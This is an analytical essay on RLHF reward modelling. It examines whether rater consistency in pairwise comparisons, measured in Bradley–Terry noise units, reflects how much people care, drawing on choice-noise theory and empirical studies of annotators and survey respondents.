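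The order of the responses is enough for a developer who only wants the best answer to one prompt, when the people comparing the answers agree. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much reward a developer can gain from a given number of comparisons when there is a single true reward. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order, but the paper's upper bound on the gain is the same with and without noise. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, until the limit on changing the original model caps it. A developer who has to weigh Ana's loss against Ben's gain also needs the sizes of the gaps.

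### Chains of intermediate options

The best defence of the noise unit is that a large gap should be measured through a chain of smaller comparisons, not a direct one. If raters pick $x$ over $m$ 75% of the time, and $m$ over $y$ 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 at each step. Odds multiply along a chain in the Bradley–Terry model, so $x$ should beat $y$ with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

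Longer chains can measure gaps that direct comparisons hardly could. Ten steps at 75% imply odds of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1, and a gap of 10.99. A thousand direct choices between the two ends would probably be unanimous. If the developer instead collects 100 choices for each of the ten steps, the estimate has a standard error of only about 0.73. The estimate also depends less on the assumed shape of the noise, since ten steps at 75% are ten JNDs under both the logit and probit models. This method is close to Bergström's proposal to count noticeable steps through every possible option, but it adds an experiment.

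For the medical answer, the developer could write versions that omit a minor warning, omit a serious one, give a misleading dose and give a dangerous dose, adding more versions wherever raters still agree completely. The spelling error has no obvious halfway point, but the developer can compare both spellings with an unrelated answer to the same question. If the correctly spelt response beats a mediocre answer 60% of the time and the misspelt one beats it 59% of the time, the implied reward gap is 0.04. If accurate medical advice beats a mediocre answer 60% of the time and dangerous advice beats it only 5% of the time, the implied gap is 3.35, about 80 times as large. I think this answers Whitfill and Slocum's example well, as long as the developer collects the indirect comparisons.

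But a gap of 0.04 predicts that the correctly spelt response will beat the misspelt one only 51% of the time, when in fact it nearly always wins. One score per response can't fit both the direct and the indirect comparisons, so the fitted gap depends on how many of each the data contain. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits whenever the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other for a given prompt, but they note that it may be wrong for pairs made by editing one response into another.

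Chains of comparisons also need links on which raters disagree a fair amount. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) analyses how errors in two links affect the third comparison they imply. Suppose $x$ beats $m$ 99% of the time and $m$ beats $y$ 2% of the time. The model implies that $x$ beats $y$ 67% of the time. If one more mistake in a hundred choices lowered the first figure to 98%, the implied figure would drop to 50%.

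Even a perfect chain measures the gap in units of choice noise. If Ben cares about the medical advice as much as Ana does but wavers more at every step, his chain will contain fewer JNDs than hers. The lengths of two chains from the same person are comparable only if that person's choices are equally noisy along both.

### Which reward data contain chains

Regular play in a sports league tends to produce chains of wins that link the teams. Glickman analyses the 2025 Major League Baseball season, in which 30 teams played 2,430 games. A path of wins linked every team to every other, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry estimates were finite.

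Preference data for language models rarely look like this. A usable chain requires the same response to appear in several comparisons, and raters must sometimes disagree about each link. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments on scaling, the training data had 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, split into 300 separate pairs per prompt, so the 300,000 comparisons contained no chain of even two links. Asking one rater to rank several responses adds links but no disagreement, because a ranking is a total order and so fails Ford's condition. To get disagreement, the developer needs several raters to rank the same responses, or one rater to judge them repeatedly. Since raters only compare answers to the same prompt, no chain of choices connects the medical question to the one with the spelling error.

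The model itself connects most reward data. If two responses have similar internal representations, the model must give them similar scores, so a comparison involving one also gives information about the other. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset connects responses in this broader sense. Their measure is low if two reward functions could agree on nearly all the gaps in the training pairs and still differ widely on the test responses. They trained a linear score on top of a frozen language model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested it on general instructions. Two datasets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the weakest connections to the test data and the lowest accuracy, 74% and 75%. The better-connected SHP and UltraFeedback reached 78% and 82%.

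The average reward gaps in these four models ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. If the gaps are read in units of choice noise, even the smallest average implies that the higher-scoring response would be chosen more than 99.9% of the time, which is far too high for models with 74 to 82% accuracy. The gaps are probably this large because the training data are nearly separable. The language model represents each response by 4,096 numbers, and a linear score with that many weights can usually fit even random labels on about 8,000 comparisons. Gaps of this size are therefore poor evidence of how consistently anyone chose and even weaker evidence of how much they cared about the choice.

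## What makes one person's choices noisier than another's

A rater can choose consistently because one response is worth much more to them than the other, or because their choices contain little noise. If noise fell as people cared more, consistent choices would be some evidence of caring. Whether noise does fall this way depends on its source.

### Sources of choice noise

| Source | Example | Would caring more reduce it? |
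|---|---|---|
| Limited discrimination | A rater can't tell which of two proofs is clearer | Only up to the limit of their skill |
| Inattention | A rater skims a long answer and misses an error | Usually, if they have time to read |
| Uncertainty about one's own preference | A rater has never considered whether a chatbot should joke about death | Eventually, if they think it through |
| Changing taste | A rater wants short answers on Monday and detailed ones on Friday | No |
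| Slips | A rater clicks the wrong button | Somewhat, because they might check |
| Fatigue | A rater has already judged 200 pairs | Only if they can rest |
| Options that are hard to compare | A rater must choose between a funny answer and a thorough one | Not necessarily, and it could make the choice harder |

When someone reverses a choice, it is often hard to tell whether they made an error or changed their mind. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, cites experiments in which people switched between the same two gambles within minutes, although neither their wealth nor anything else relevant had changed. Tastes are unlikely to change that quickly, but a change is harder to rule out over several days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The remaining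 cases could be errors or changes of mind.

A person's choices can vary because they change their mind rather than because they make mistakes, and this variation can hide strong preferences. Suppose Ben prefers the short answer by 3 noise units on half of the days and the long one by 3 on the other half. Over many days he picks each equally often, so a reward model gives them equal scores. Those scores correctly represent his average preference, but not how strongly he prefers one answer on any particular day.

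*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes answers by how much of a preference lies behind them. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks $x$ in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference for it, but they object that random utility models can't distinguish this person from one whose choices depend on the wording or order of the responses.

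Some errors make choices more consistent. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the example of Linda, a former philosophy student who campaigned against discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who makes this mistake every time will look very reliable, as will one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

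### Caution, skill and processing noise

Psychologists often model a choice as a build-up of evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, the rater keeps a mental tally that starts at zero. The tally moves towards $x$ at an average rate $v$, while random fluctuations of size $c$ push it up and down. The rater picks $x$ if the tally reaches $a$ and $y$ if it reaches $-a$. A cautious rater has a large $a$ and so waits for more evidence.

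The rate is proportional to the utility gap, so $v = kg$, where $k$ measures how efficiently the rater turns a difference in value into evidence.

To find the choice probability, let $X$ be the current tally and consider $\exp(-2vX/c^2)$. The average of this quantity stays constant, because the effect of the drift exactly cancels the effect of the fluctuations. It starts at 1. If we write $q = \exp(-2av/c^2)$, it ends at $q$ when the rater picks $x$ and at $1/q$ when the rater picks $y$. Therefore

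$$Pq+\frac{1-P}{q}=1, \quad\text{which gives}\quad P=\frac{1}{1+q}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2av/c^2)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with noise scale

$$s=\frac{c^2}{2ak}.$$

In *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023), Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the utility fitted to the choices equals the underlying utility multiplied by the boundary, which they call a "magnification lens". In reward modelling, the boundary magnifies the preferences of cautious raters.

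The table compares Ana with four versions of Ben. Three of them care exactly as much as she does.

| Rater | Utility gap $g$ | Boundary $a$ | Efficiency $k$ | Noise $c^2$ | Picks the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88.1% |
| Ben, if hasty | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Ben, if less skilled | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Ben, if distracted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 73.1% |
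| Ben, if he cares half as much | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |

The fitted reward gap is 2 for Ana and 1 for every version of Ben. The last row is the only one where this difference reflects how much they care. Baldassi and colleagues show that decision times can help by revealing the boundary, if we fix the size of the noise. But decision times can't separate the less skilled Ben from the one who cares half as much, because $g$ and $k$ affect both times and choices only through their product.

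### What attention costs

Caution is a trait of the rater in the drift-diffusion model, but a decision in the theory of rational inattention. People could find out exactly which option is better, but they stop when learning more isn't worth the effort.

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) prove, without assuming Gumbel errors, that choices can be logit when acquiring information reduces a person's utility. They measure information by how much it reduces entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the person would have to ask to resolve their uncertainty. Each unit of information reduces the person's utility by $\lambda$.

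Two responses are enough to show how it works. Suppose that one response is better by $g$, and that before reading them the rater thinks either is equally likely to be the better one. The rater decides how carefully to read, and so chooses the probability $p$ of picking the better response. Guessing ($p = 0.5$) costs nothing, and certainty costs $\lambda\ln 2$. In general, the rater maximises

$$pg-\lambda\left[\ln 2+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

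At the best $p$, a slightly more accurate choice gains exactly as much as it costs:

$$g=\lambda\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\lambda}}.$$

The noise scale $\lambda$ is now the utility a person gives up per unit of information. One just noticeable difference, $\lambda\ln 3$, is therefore the utility they would give up to learn which of three equally likely possibilities is true.

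Suppose Ana and Ben both have a utility gap of 2 between two responses, but the effort of acquiring each unit of information lowers Ana's utility by 1 and Ben's by 2, perhaps because he is reading in his second language. Ana acquires 0.47 bits of information and picks the better response 88.1% of the time, while Ben acquires 0.16 bits and picks it 73.1% of the time. Both are acting sensibly and care equally, but Ana's fitted utility gap is twice Ben's.

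This gives the noise unit a clearer meaning. If the same amount of attention reduced everyone's utility equally, dividing by $\lambda$ would put everyone on a common scale, and the sum in noise units would be the utilitarian's sum. But saying that an hour of careful reading reduces Ana's utility as much as it reduces Ben's is itself an interpersonal comparison. If Ben felt everything twice as strongly, including the tedium of reading, $g$ and $\lambda$ would both double and his choices would stay the same.

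Careful reading is also likely to be a greater sacrifice for some people than for others. Suppose a developer pays by the comparison and Ben is poorer than Ana. A minute of careful reading costs both of them the same amount of money, but Ben needs the money more, so he has a stronger reason to hurry. His choices become noisier and his preferences count for less. Counting just noticeable differences would therefore work against the poorer person here, whereas it favoured the poor in Argenziano and Gilboa's tax example.

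The simple formula also requires that the rater sees no difference between the options before reading. Matějka and McKay show that the rater's expectations otherwise add a separate term to the log-odds. Suppose Ben expects long answers to be better and picks the longer one in 90% of all comparisons. In a pair where the shorter answer is better by 2, his log-odds for the longer one are $\ln 9 - 2/2$, or about 1.2, so he picks the worse answer 77% of the time. When attention takes effort, a rater can therefore be consistently wrong, and more data won't correct the fitted reward.

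### Whether people who care more choose more consistently

Rational inattention provides the best argument for a link. Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying all the payoffs by a constant has the same effect as dividing the cost of information by it. If Ana's utility gap rises from 1 to 2 and $\lambda$ stays at 1, she reads more carefully and picks the better response in 88.1% of comparisons, up from 73.1%. This fits experience, since most people take more care choosing a house than a sandwich.

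The argument assumes that the rater has more attention to give. If a rater can process only a fixed amount of information per comparison, that limit alone determines $p$, and the rater picks the better response equally often whether the gap is 1 or 1,000. In Matějka and McKay's terms, $\lambda$ becomes the value of slightly relaxing the limit, and it rises in proportion to the stakes. A developer who allows thirty seconds per comparison comes close to imposing such a limit.

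The argument also assumes that people get what they choose. House buyers have to live in the house, but paid raters rarely have to use the response they pick, and a single label hardly changes the trained model. Raters are more likely to read carefully because of conscientiousness, pay or fear of failing an attention check, and none of these has to increase with the utility gap.

Consistency could be evidence of who cares more and still exaggerate the difference. In the drift-diffusion model, suppose Ana cares twice as much as Ben, which doubles her drift rate. If their decision boundaries are equal, the reward gap inferred from her choices is twice his, which is correct. If caring more also makes her twice as cautious, her inferred reward gap is four times his, because the extra caring doubles both her drift rate and her boundary.

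When considerations conflict, a person with a larger utility gap and more at stake can choose less consistently than someone with a smaller gap. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research on political opinions which suggests that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer according to whichever come to mind. Suppose a user asks for an honest opinion of a poem about their dead mother. For Ben, honesty favours the frank response $x$ by 10 units and kindness favours the gentle response $y$ by 8, so his utility gap is 2. Ana cares a little about honesty and nothing about kindness, and her gap is 1. If the force of each consideration varies independently between occasions, with a standard deviation of 20% of its size, Ben's gap has a standard deviation of 2.56 and he picks $x$ 78% of the time. Ana's gap has a standard deviation of 0.2, and she practically always picks $x$.

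Anxiety could make a rater's choices either more consistent or noisier. An anxious rater might reread every answer, which raises the boundary $a$, or might be too worried to concentrate, which raises the noise $c$. So there is no general reason to expect the people who care most to be the most consistent.

### Noise that depends on the pair

A rater may have no single noise scale, as in the earlier example of the poem drafts and the joke. Wilcox's theory of contextual utility offers one possible reason, by assuming that noise is proportional to the range of outcomes in the pair. He took the idea from perception experiments, in which listeners confuse the same two tones more often when the experiment uses a wider range of tones. Let $R$ be the utility difference between the best and worst possible outcomes in the pair, and let $m$ be the person's precision. With logistic noise,

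$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-mg/R)},$$

so the noise scale is $R/m$.

Wilcox developed contextual utility to solve a problem with attitudes to risk. Suppose Ana and Ben can each choose between £100 for certain and an even chance of £50 or £150. Ana's utility for $z$ pounds is $\ln z$ and Ben's is $2\sqrt z$, so Ana is more averse to risk and should be more likely to take the certain £100. But the utility gap between the options is 0.14 for her and 0.68 for him, so if both have a noise scale of 1, she takes the £100 54% of the time and he takes it 66% of the time. The prediction is backwards because the sizes of the two utility functions are unrelated. Contextual utility divides Ana's gap by her range of 1.10 and Ben's by his range of 10.35. With a precision of 10 for both, Ana takes the £100 79% of the time and Ben takes it 66% of the time.

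Wilcox found that contextual utility explained a set of experimental choices between gambles as well as or better than its rivals, and was especially good at predicting new choices. If contextual utility is right, multiplying all of a person's utilities by any number, as when someone cares twice as much about everything, doesn't change how consistently they choose, because $g$ and $R$ grow together. A noise unit is then a fixed fraction of the range of outcomes in the pair, which resembles the equal-range rule that Bergström rejected as a way to compare people.

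If raters follow contextual utility, reward gaps would be smaller in high-stakes pairs. Suppose the possible consequences of two medical answers span 100 units of utility, and those of two restaurant recommendations span 10. The same utility gap would produce a reward gap one tenth as large for the medical answers. The evidence for contextual utility comes from gambles with known outcomes, so it is uncertain whether raters of AI responses behave this way.

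Attention can also vary between pairs, because some important differences are hard to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that limited attention just rescales the reward if attention is the same for every pair, but can change the ranking if attention varies.

In the paper's example, three responses $x$, $y$ and $w$ are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters find it easy to compare $y$ with $w$ but hard to compare $x$ with either. With one choice of numbers, $x$ beats both $y$ and $w$ 60% of the time, while $y$ beats $w$ 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But if the three pairs are equally common, $y$ has an average win rate of 64% and $x$ has 60%, so the Bradley–Terry model scores $y$ above $x$. This error can occur even when raters don't disagree, and it doesn't disappear with more data.

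The paper also looks for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena. It finds that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds is cyclic, a pattern that no set of scores can fit, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only chance could create cycles. Pooling different voters and prompts could also create cycles, so the result is consistent with uneven attention but doesn't establish it.

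### Changes in a rater's state

The same rater may also judge the same pair differently at different times of the day or week. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reviews research showing that annotators do worse as sessions get longer and more repetitive. Suppose tiredness doubles Ana's noise scale every afternoon, so a gap of 2 noise units becomes 1. If she does half of her work in the afternoon, she picks the response she values more 80.6% of the time overall, and her fitted gap is 1.42, although she values the responses the same all day.

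A rater's standards can also shift. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, and could mark them as annoying. One annotator labelled two batches on different days, and marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, which looks more like a change of standard between days than growing fatigue, though two annotators are too few to show how common such shifts are.

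Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens when many raters shift in the same direction. They suggest, for example, that raters under prolonged stress may come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. In their model, the Bradley–Terry scores depend on the rater's state. If a fraction $f$ of the choices come from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing $x$ by $\delta$, the pooled win rate rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, choices that would have split evenly split 53 to 47, and the reward model fits a score gap of 0.12.

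Independent shifts in random directions would largely average out across raters, but a shared shift would remain no matter how many labels the developer collects. Raters who work for the same company under the same conditions could easily share one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis to test. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses. If they are right, a group of stressed raters could look highly consistent, and the reward model would learn the effect of their working conditions as a strong preference.

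## Evidence on whether consistent raters care more

Choices alone can't show whether a consistent rater cares more or just has less noise. A direct test needs a separate measure of caring, such as what raters would pay for the better response or how important they say the issue is to them, and few studies of consistency include one.

### What a direct test would estimate

Let $z = g/s$ be a rater's gap in noise units, so that $\log z = \log g - \log s$. Suppose that across raters $\log g$ and $\log s$ vary independently and follow normal curves, with variances $V_g$ and $V_s$. For each increase of 1 in $\log z$, our best estimate of $\log g$ should then rise by

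$$b=\frac{V_g}{V_g+V_s}.$$

A rater whose gap is twice as large in noise units typically cares $2^b$ times as much. If everyone is equally noisy, $b$ is 1 and comparing gaps in noise units correctly shows how much more one rater cares than another. If everyone cares equally, $b$ is 0 and consistency is no evidence of caring. If caring and noise vary by the same amount, $b$ is one half, so a rater with twice the gap typically cares only 1.41 times as much. Comparing gaps in noise units would then usually identify the rater who cares more but exaggerate the difference.

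Caring and noise may also go together. If their logarithms have covariance $C$, the formula becomes

$$b=\frac{V_g-C}{V_g+V_s-2C}.$$

This is negative when $C$ exceeds $V_g$, which happens if doubling how much people care typically more than doubles their noise. Less consistent raters would then tend to care more.

To estimate $b$, a researcher needs $z$ for each rater as well as the separate measure of caring. Repeated questions can supply $z$. Someone who picks their preferred response with probability $p$ gives the same answer twice with probability $a = p^2+(1-p)^2$, which we can solve for $p$:

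$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

| Gives the same answer twice | Picks the preferred response | Gap in noise units |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.4% | 0.96 |
| 70% | 81.6% | 1.49 |
| 80% | 88.7% | 2.06 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 2.89 |

Modest differences in consistency imply large differences in $z$. A rater who repeats 80% of their answers has a gap 38% larger than one who repeats 70%.

Estimating this for an individual takes many repetitions. Jenke and King, in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, report that about 25% of survey respondents change their answer when asked the same two-option question again, even if nothing relevant has changed and they don't remember being asked before. If all respondents were alike, each would have a gap of 1.76 noise units. But we would see the same 25% if half of them never changed their answer and the other half tossed a coin. Even with 20 repeated questions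 per person, the measured rate for someone whose true rate is 80% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, nearly the distance between two rows of the table.

### Importance and the stability of opinions

The best evidence for a link between consistency and caring comes from political science, where researchers have long measured caring separately from consistency by asking people how important an issue is to them. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance*, which credits work by Krosnick from 1990, says that the importance people attach to an issue helps explain how stable their attitudes towards it are.

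This evidence does not establish whether a developer's more consistent raters care more. People who consider an issue important may have read and argued about it for years, and this familiarity could stabilise their answers regardless of what they have at stake. Raters comparing two explanations of photosynthesis have no such history. Stability over months or years also depends on whether people change their minds, not only on the noise in each answer. And one person's "very important" may describe the same feeling as another's "somewhat important", so the ratings don't share a common scale.

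We should also expect a positive relationship if noise has nothing to do with caring. As long as some people have larger utility gaps than others and the noise scale varies independently, the people with larger gaps will be more consistent. We therefore can't tell from the existence of a correlation whether $b$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and the value of $b$ determines how badly the noise unit exaggerates.

In Jenke and King's *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, respondents chose between two hypothetical political candidates. An appendix plots how often they changed their answer against the number of attributes the candidates shared. They switched more often when the candidates were more alike, as random utility models predict. This supports the idea that people choose more consistently when the utility gap between the options is larger, but it doesn't measure how much one respondent cares compared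 with another.

Economists have also studied cognitive uncertainty, which is a person's own doubt about whether they are choosing what is best for them. Asking raters about it could help a developer predict which of them will choose inconsistently, but it is a poor measure of how much they care. A patient can agonise over two cancer treatments, very unsure which is better, yet be completely sure which of two pens they prefer.

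### Willingness to pay for a better response

Whitfill and Slocum measured how much labelers care about the difference between two AI responses. They hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. For each pair, the labeler stated the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. No money changed hands, and some labels used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit instead of a dollar. The answers look sensible. One labeler gave 6.34 to a pair in which the worse response to a question about data structures was just the error message "#NAME?". A pair of adequate answers about the nuclear family got 0.13.

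Whitfill and Slocum then trained one language model on the stated amounts and another on the choices alone, using DPO. They compared the reward gaps implied by each model with amounts that neither model had seen. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. They conclude from this that Bradley–Terry measures the strength of preferences poorly.

The result is weaker evidence about choice noise than it seems. Only one labeler judged each training pair, so the choice-trained model had to infer from similar pairs how often people would waver. The comparison also favours the other model, because its training minimised the same squared error that the test measured.

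Suppose the choice-trained gaps and the stated amounts both average zero, have the same variance and have a correlation of 0.2. The mean squared error between them is then $2(1-0.2) = 1.6$ times the variance. Predicting a gap of zero for every pair would give an error equal to the variance, which is 37.5% lower, even though that prediction contains no information about the strength of anyone's preferences.

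Whitfill and Slocum also argue that Bradley–Terry must be wrong because the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This seems to be a mistake. The model's logistic curve describes the error in repeated judgments of a single pair, and the model makes no prediction about how the gaps are distributed across 25,000 different pairs.

In a smaller but more convincing experiment, labelers saw two models that differed on only three prompts. They gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on the amounts selected a model the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on the choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. So the amounts contain information about how much a person cares about one prompt relative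 to another, and single choices miss some of it.

The experiment compares each labeler's judgments only with that labeler's own overall preference, so it doesn't show whether one labeler cares more than another. The main dataset can't show this either, because Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. If Ana's amounts were \$1, \$2 and \$3, and Ben's were \$10, \$20 and \$30, the two sets would be identical after scaling. The scaling is reasonable if Ben is just freer with imaginary money, but it also removes any evidence that he cares more.

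The study therefore measures how much labelers care but not how consistent each one is. Labelers agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small set of shared pairs, but that figure combines noise with differences in taste. A researcher could test directly whether consistent raters care more by having several hundred raters judge the same pairs twice and state a dollar amount each time, then keeping the unscaled amounts. The researcher would still have to decide whether a dollar means the same to each rater.

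### Inconsistent judgments of AI responses and prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in several ways but did not separately measure how much raters care. They analysed PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100.

In 44 cases in PRISM, a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to exactly the same response from the same model, with an average difference of 35 points. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

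If the classification is right, many inconsistent answers come from people with little at stake in the question, which would support treating consistency as a sign of caring. But Ghafouri and colleagues judged this mainly from the content. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind the scores, and nobody asked the raters whether they cared. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so we can't make the comparison that matters, which is whether people are less consistent about greetings than about politics.

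It is also unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. The main text reports score differences of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, or 20%. The appendix, using the same cut-off for similarity, reports them in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs, or 55%.

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of comparisons, an annotator's ratings of two such prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. Individual noise doesn't explain all of these differences. The two reactor prompts had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, and independent errors would mostly have cancelled out across 91 people. The annotators must have shared a reaction to the wording or seen a real difference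 between the requests.

#### The inconsistency ratio

Their main results use another measure. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected from the same number of ratings drawn at random from all of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary about as much within a theme as they do overall.

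This "inconsistency ratio" compares ratings of *different* prompts, so it can be high for someone who makes no errors. Suppose Ana rates every prompt about violence at 95, while Ben gives 20 to a question about a historical battle and 95 to a request for help with an attack. Ben may have the higher ratio because he draws finer distinctions, and he might give the same ratings if asked again.

Annotators with lower ratios gave higher harm ratings (the correlation between ratio and average rating was −0.65). The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues incorrectly describe this difference as the amount by which filtering shifts the mean rating. If the halves are equal in size and rated the same prompts, removing the less consistent half raises the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

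They also report that filtering changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To simulate a small labelling budget, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and checked whether most gave a rating above 50. In the appendix, 17 prompts changed verdict when the five came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. A developer who read a low ratio as a sign of caring would therefore give more weight to strict annotators, and the resulting model would probably refuse more requests. The strict annotators may care more about harm, but they may just apply a simpler rule.

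#### Whether inconsistency is a stable trait

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable individual trait. They fitted a statistical model to 2,216 ratios from 97 annotators. Education, income, age, politics and the other recorded characteristics explained almost none of the variance. Of the remaining variance, differences between annotators accounted for about 11%, differences between themes accounted for 51%, and the rest was specific to an annotator's ratings on one theme.

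Their numbers support a narrower conclusion, that we can't predict the ratio from a person's characteristics. Each annotator had a ratio for about 23 themes, so averaging a person's ratios would cancel most of the theme-specific variation. It would shrink the leftover variance from 0.026 to about 0.001, well below the variance of 0.008 between annotators. On these figures, some annotators have reliably higher ratios than others. This calculation overstates the reliability somewhat, because the same prompt can belong to several themes, but the data fit a lasting difference between strict and discriminating annotators at least as well as a temporary state.

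### Consistency, education and wealth

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports an online economics experiment on who chooses consistently. Each of 1,182 Dutch adults made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, X and Y. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from decision to decision. At the end, the computer picked one decision at random and paid out one of its two accounts, with equal chances for each, at 25 cents a point.

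Choi and colleagues looked for choices that contradict each other instead of repeating questions. Suppose a point costs 1 in either account, X or Y, and Ana has a budget of 60. She puts 30 points in each account, although 44 points in X and 10 in Y would have cost only 54. In a later decision, the price of a point in Y falls to 0.6 and her budget is 50. She picks 44 and 10, although 30 and 30 would have cost only 48. No stable preference that favors more points over fewer can explain both choices. Shrinking her budgets by slightly more than 4% would put the 30–30 split out of reach in the later decision and remove the contradiction, so her consistency score is 0.96.

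The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. Choi and colleagues found that the necessary shrinkage was 3.3 percentage points larger for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes. It was also 2.6 points larger for less educated people, 2.4 points larger for women and 5.1 points larger for older people. Among 517 households, a one standard deviation higher score for the person who managed the finances was associated with 18% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 15% and 19%.

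The study didn't measure how much participants cared, and Choi and colleagues interpret the scores as decision-making ability. Everyone faced the same prizes, worth at most €25, and the poorer participants were less consistent. If that amount matters more to a poorer person, as most economists would assume, then the participants with more at stake were less consistent. A developer who took the scores as evidence of caring would have concluded instead that €25 mattered more to the richer participants. The comparison isn't a clean test, since the poorer participants may also have had less time or less practice in reading graphs.

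A high score doesn't require attention. Someone who always puts everything in account X never contradicts themselves, so they get a perfect score. This is a bad strategy whenever Y is cheaper, because both accounts are equally likely to pay out. Twenty-nine of the 1,182 participants did this almost every time. A rater who always clicks the left response is similarly consistent when the order of the responses stays fixed.

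Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested how stable such scores are, using new and published data from more than 1,600 people. Their measure of reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. In the Dutch data, reliability was 0.50 when one half of each person's decisions was compared with the other half. In a new experiment, 148 people repeatedly divided money between themselves and their best friend. Reliability was between 0.43 and 0.52 when they were retested on the same version of the task, and about 0.4 between different versions, such as a slider and a diagram.

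Unreliable scores like these make any real relationship look weaker. If consistency had a true correlation of 0.4 with caring, a consistency score with a reliability of 0.5 would show a correlation of about 0.28, even if caring were measured perfectly. Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability mainly to how little people differ, and less to large measurement errors. There may therefore be little lasting variation to use in weighting people by their consistency.

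#### Raising the stakes

An experimenter can change how much people care by changing the prizes. If multiplying every prize by ten makes people's repeated choices more consistent, then noise doesn't grow in proportion to the stakes. Two theories of choice noise make different predictions here. Rational inattention predicts that choices will become more consistent, while contextual utility predicts no change if the larger prizes multiply all the utilities by the same number.

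None of the experiments above tests this. The datasets that Nitsch and colleagues analysed include both paid and hypothetical choices, but they also differ in task, participants and number of decisions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of payment.

A successful stakes experiment would also answer only part of the question. It would compare Ana facing a €5 prize with Ana facing a €50 prize, with the same skill, patience and eyesight in both cases. All of these can differ between Ana and Ben. In terms of the earlier formula, changing one person's stakes shows how noise responds to caring, but not how much noise varies between people for other reasons.

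### Who wavers in surveys about health care

Health policy researchers often use discrete-choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical services that differ in features such as cost and waiting time. These choices resemble the comparisons used to train a reward model, and many of the experiments include a check for consistency.

In a Swiss experiment on outpatient care with 4,745 participants, 26% failed the check. *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision-Making* reports that failure was related to low education and lower health literacy, but cautions that it may reflect learning or fatigue rather than irrationality. The analysis includes all participants so that the sample still represents the population. The study did not separately measure how much participants cared about the options.

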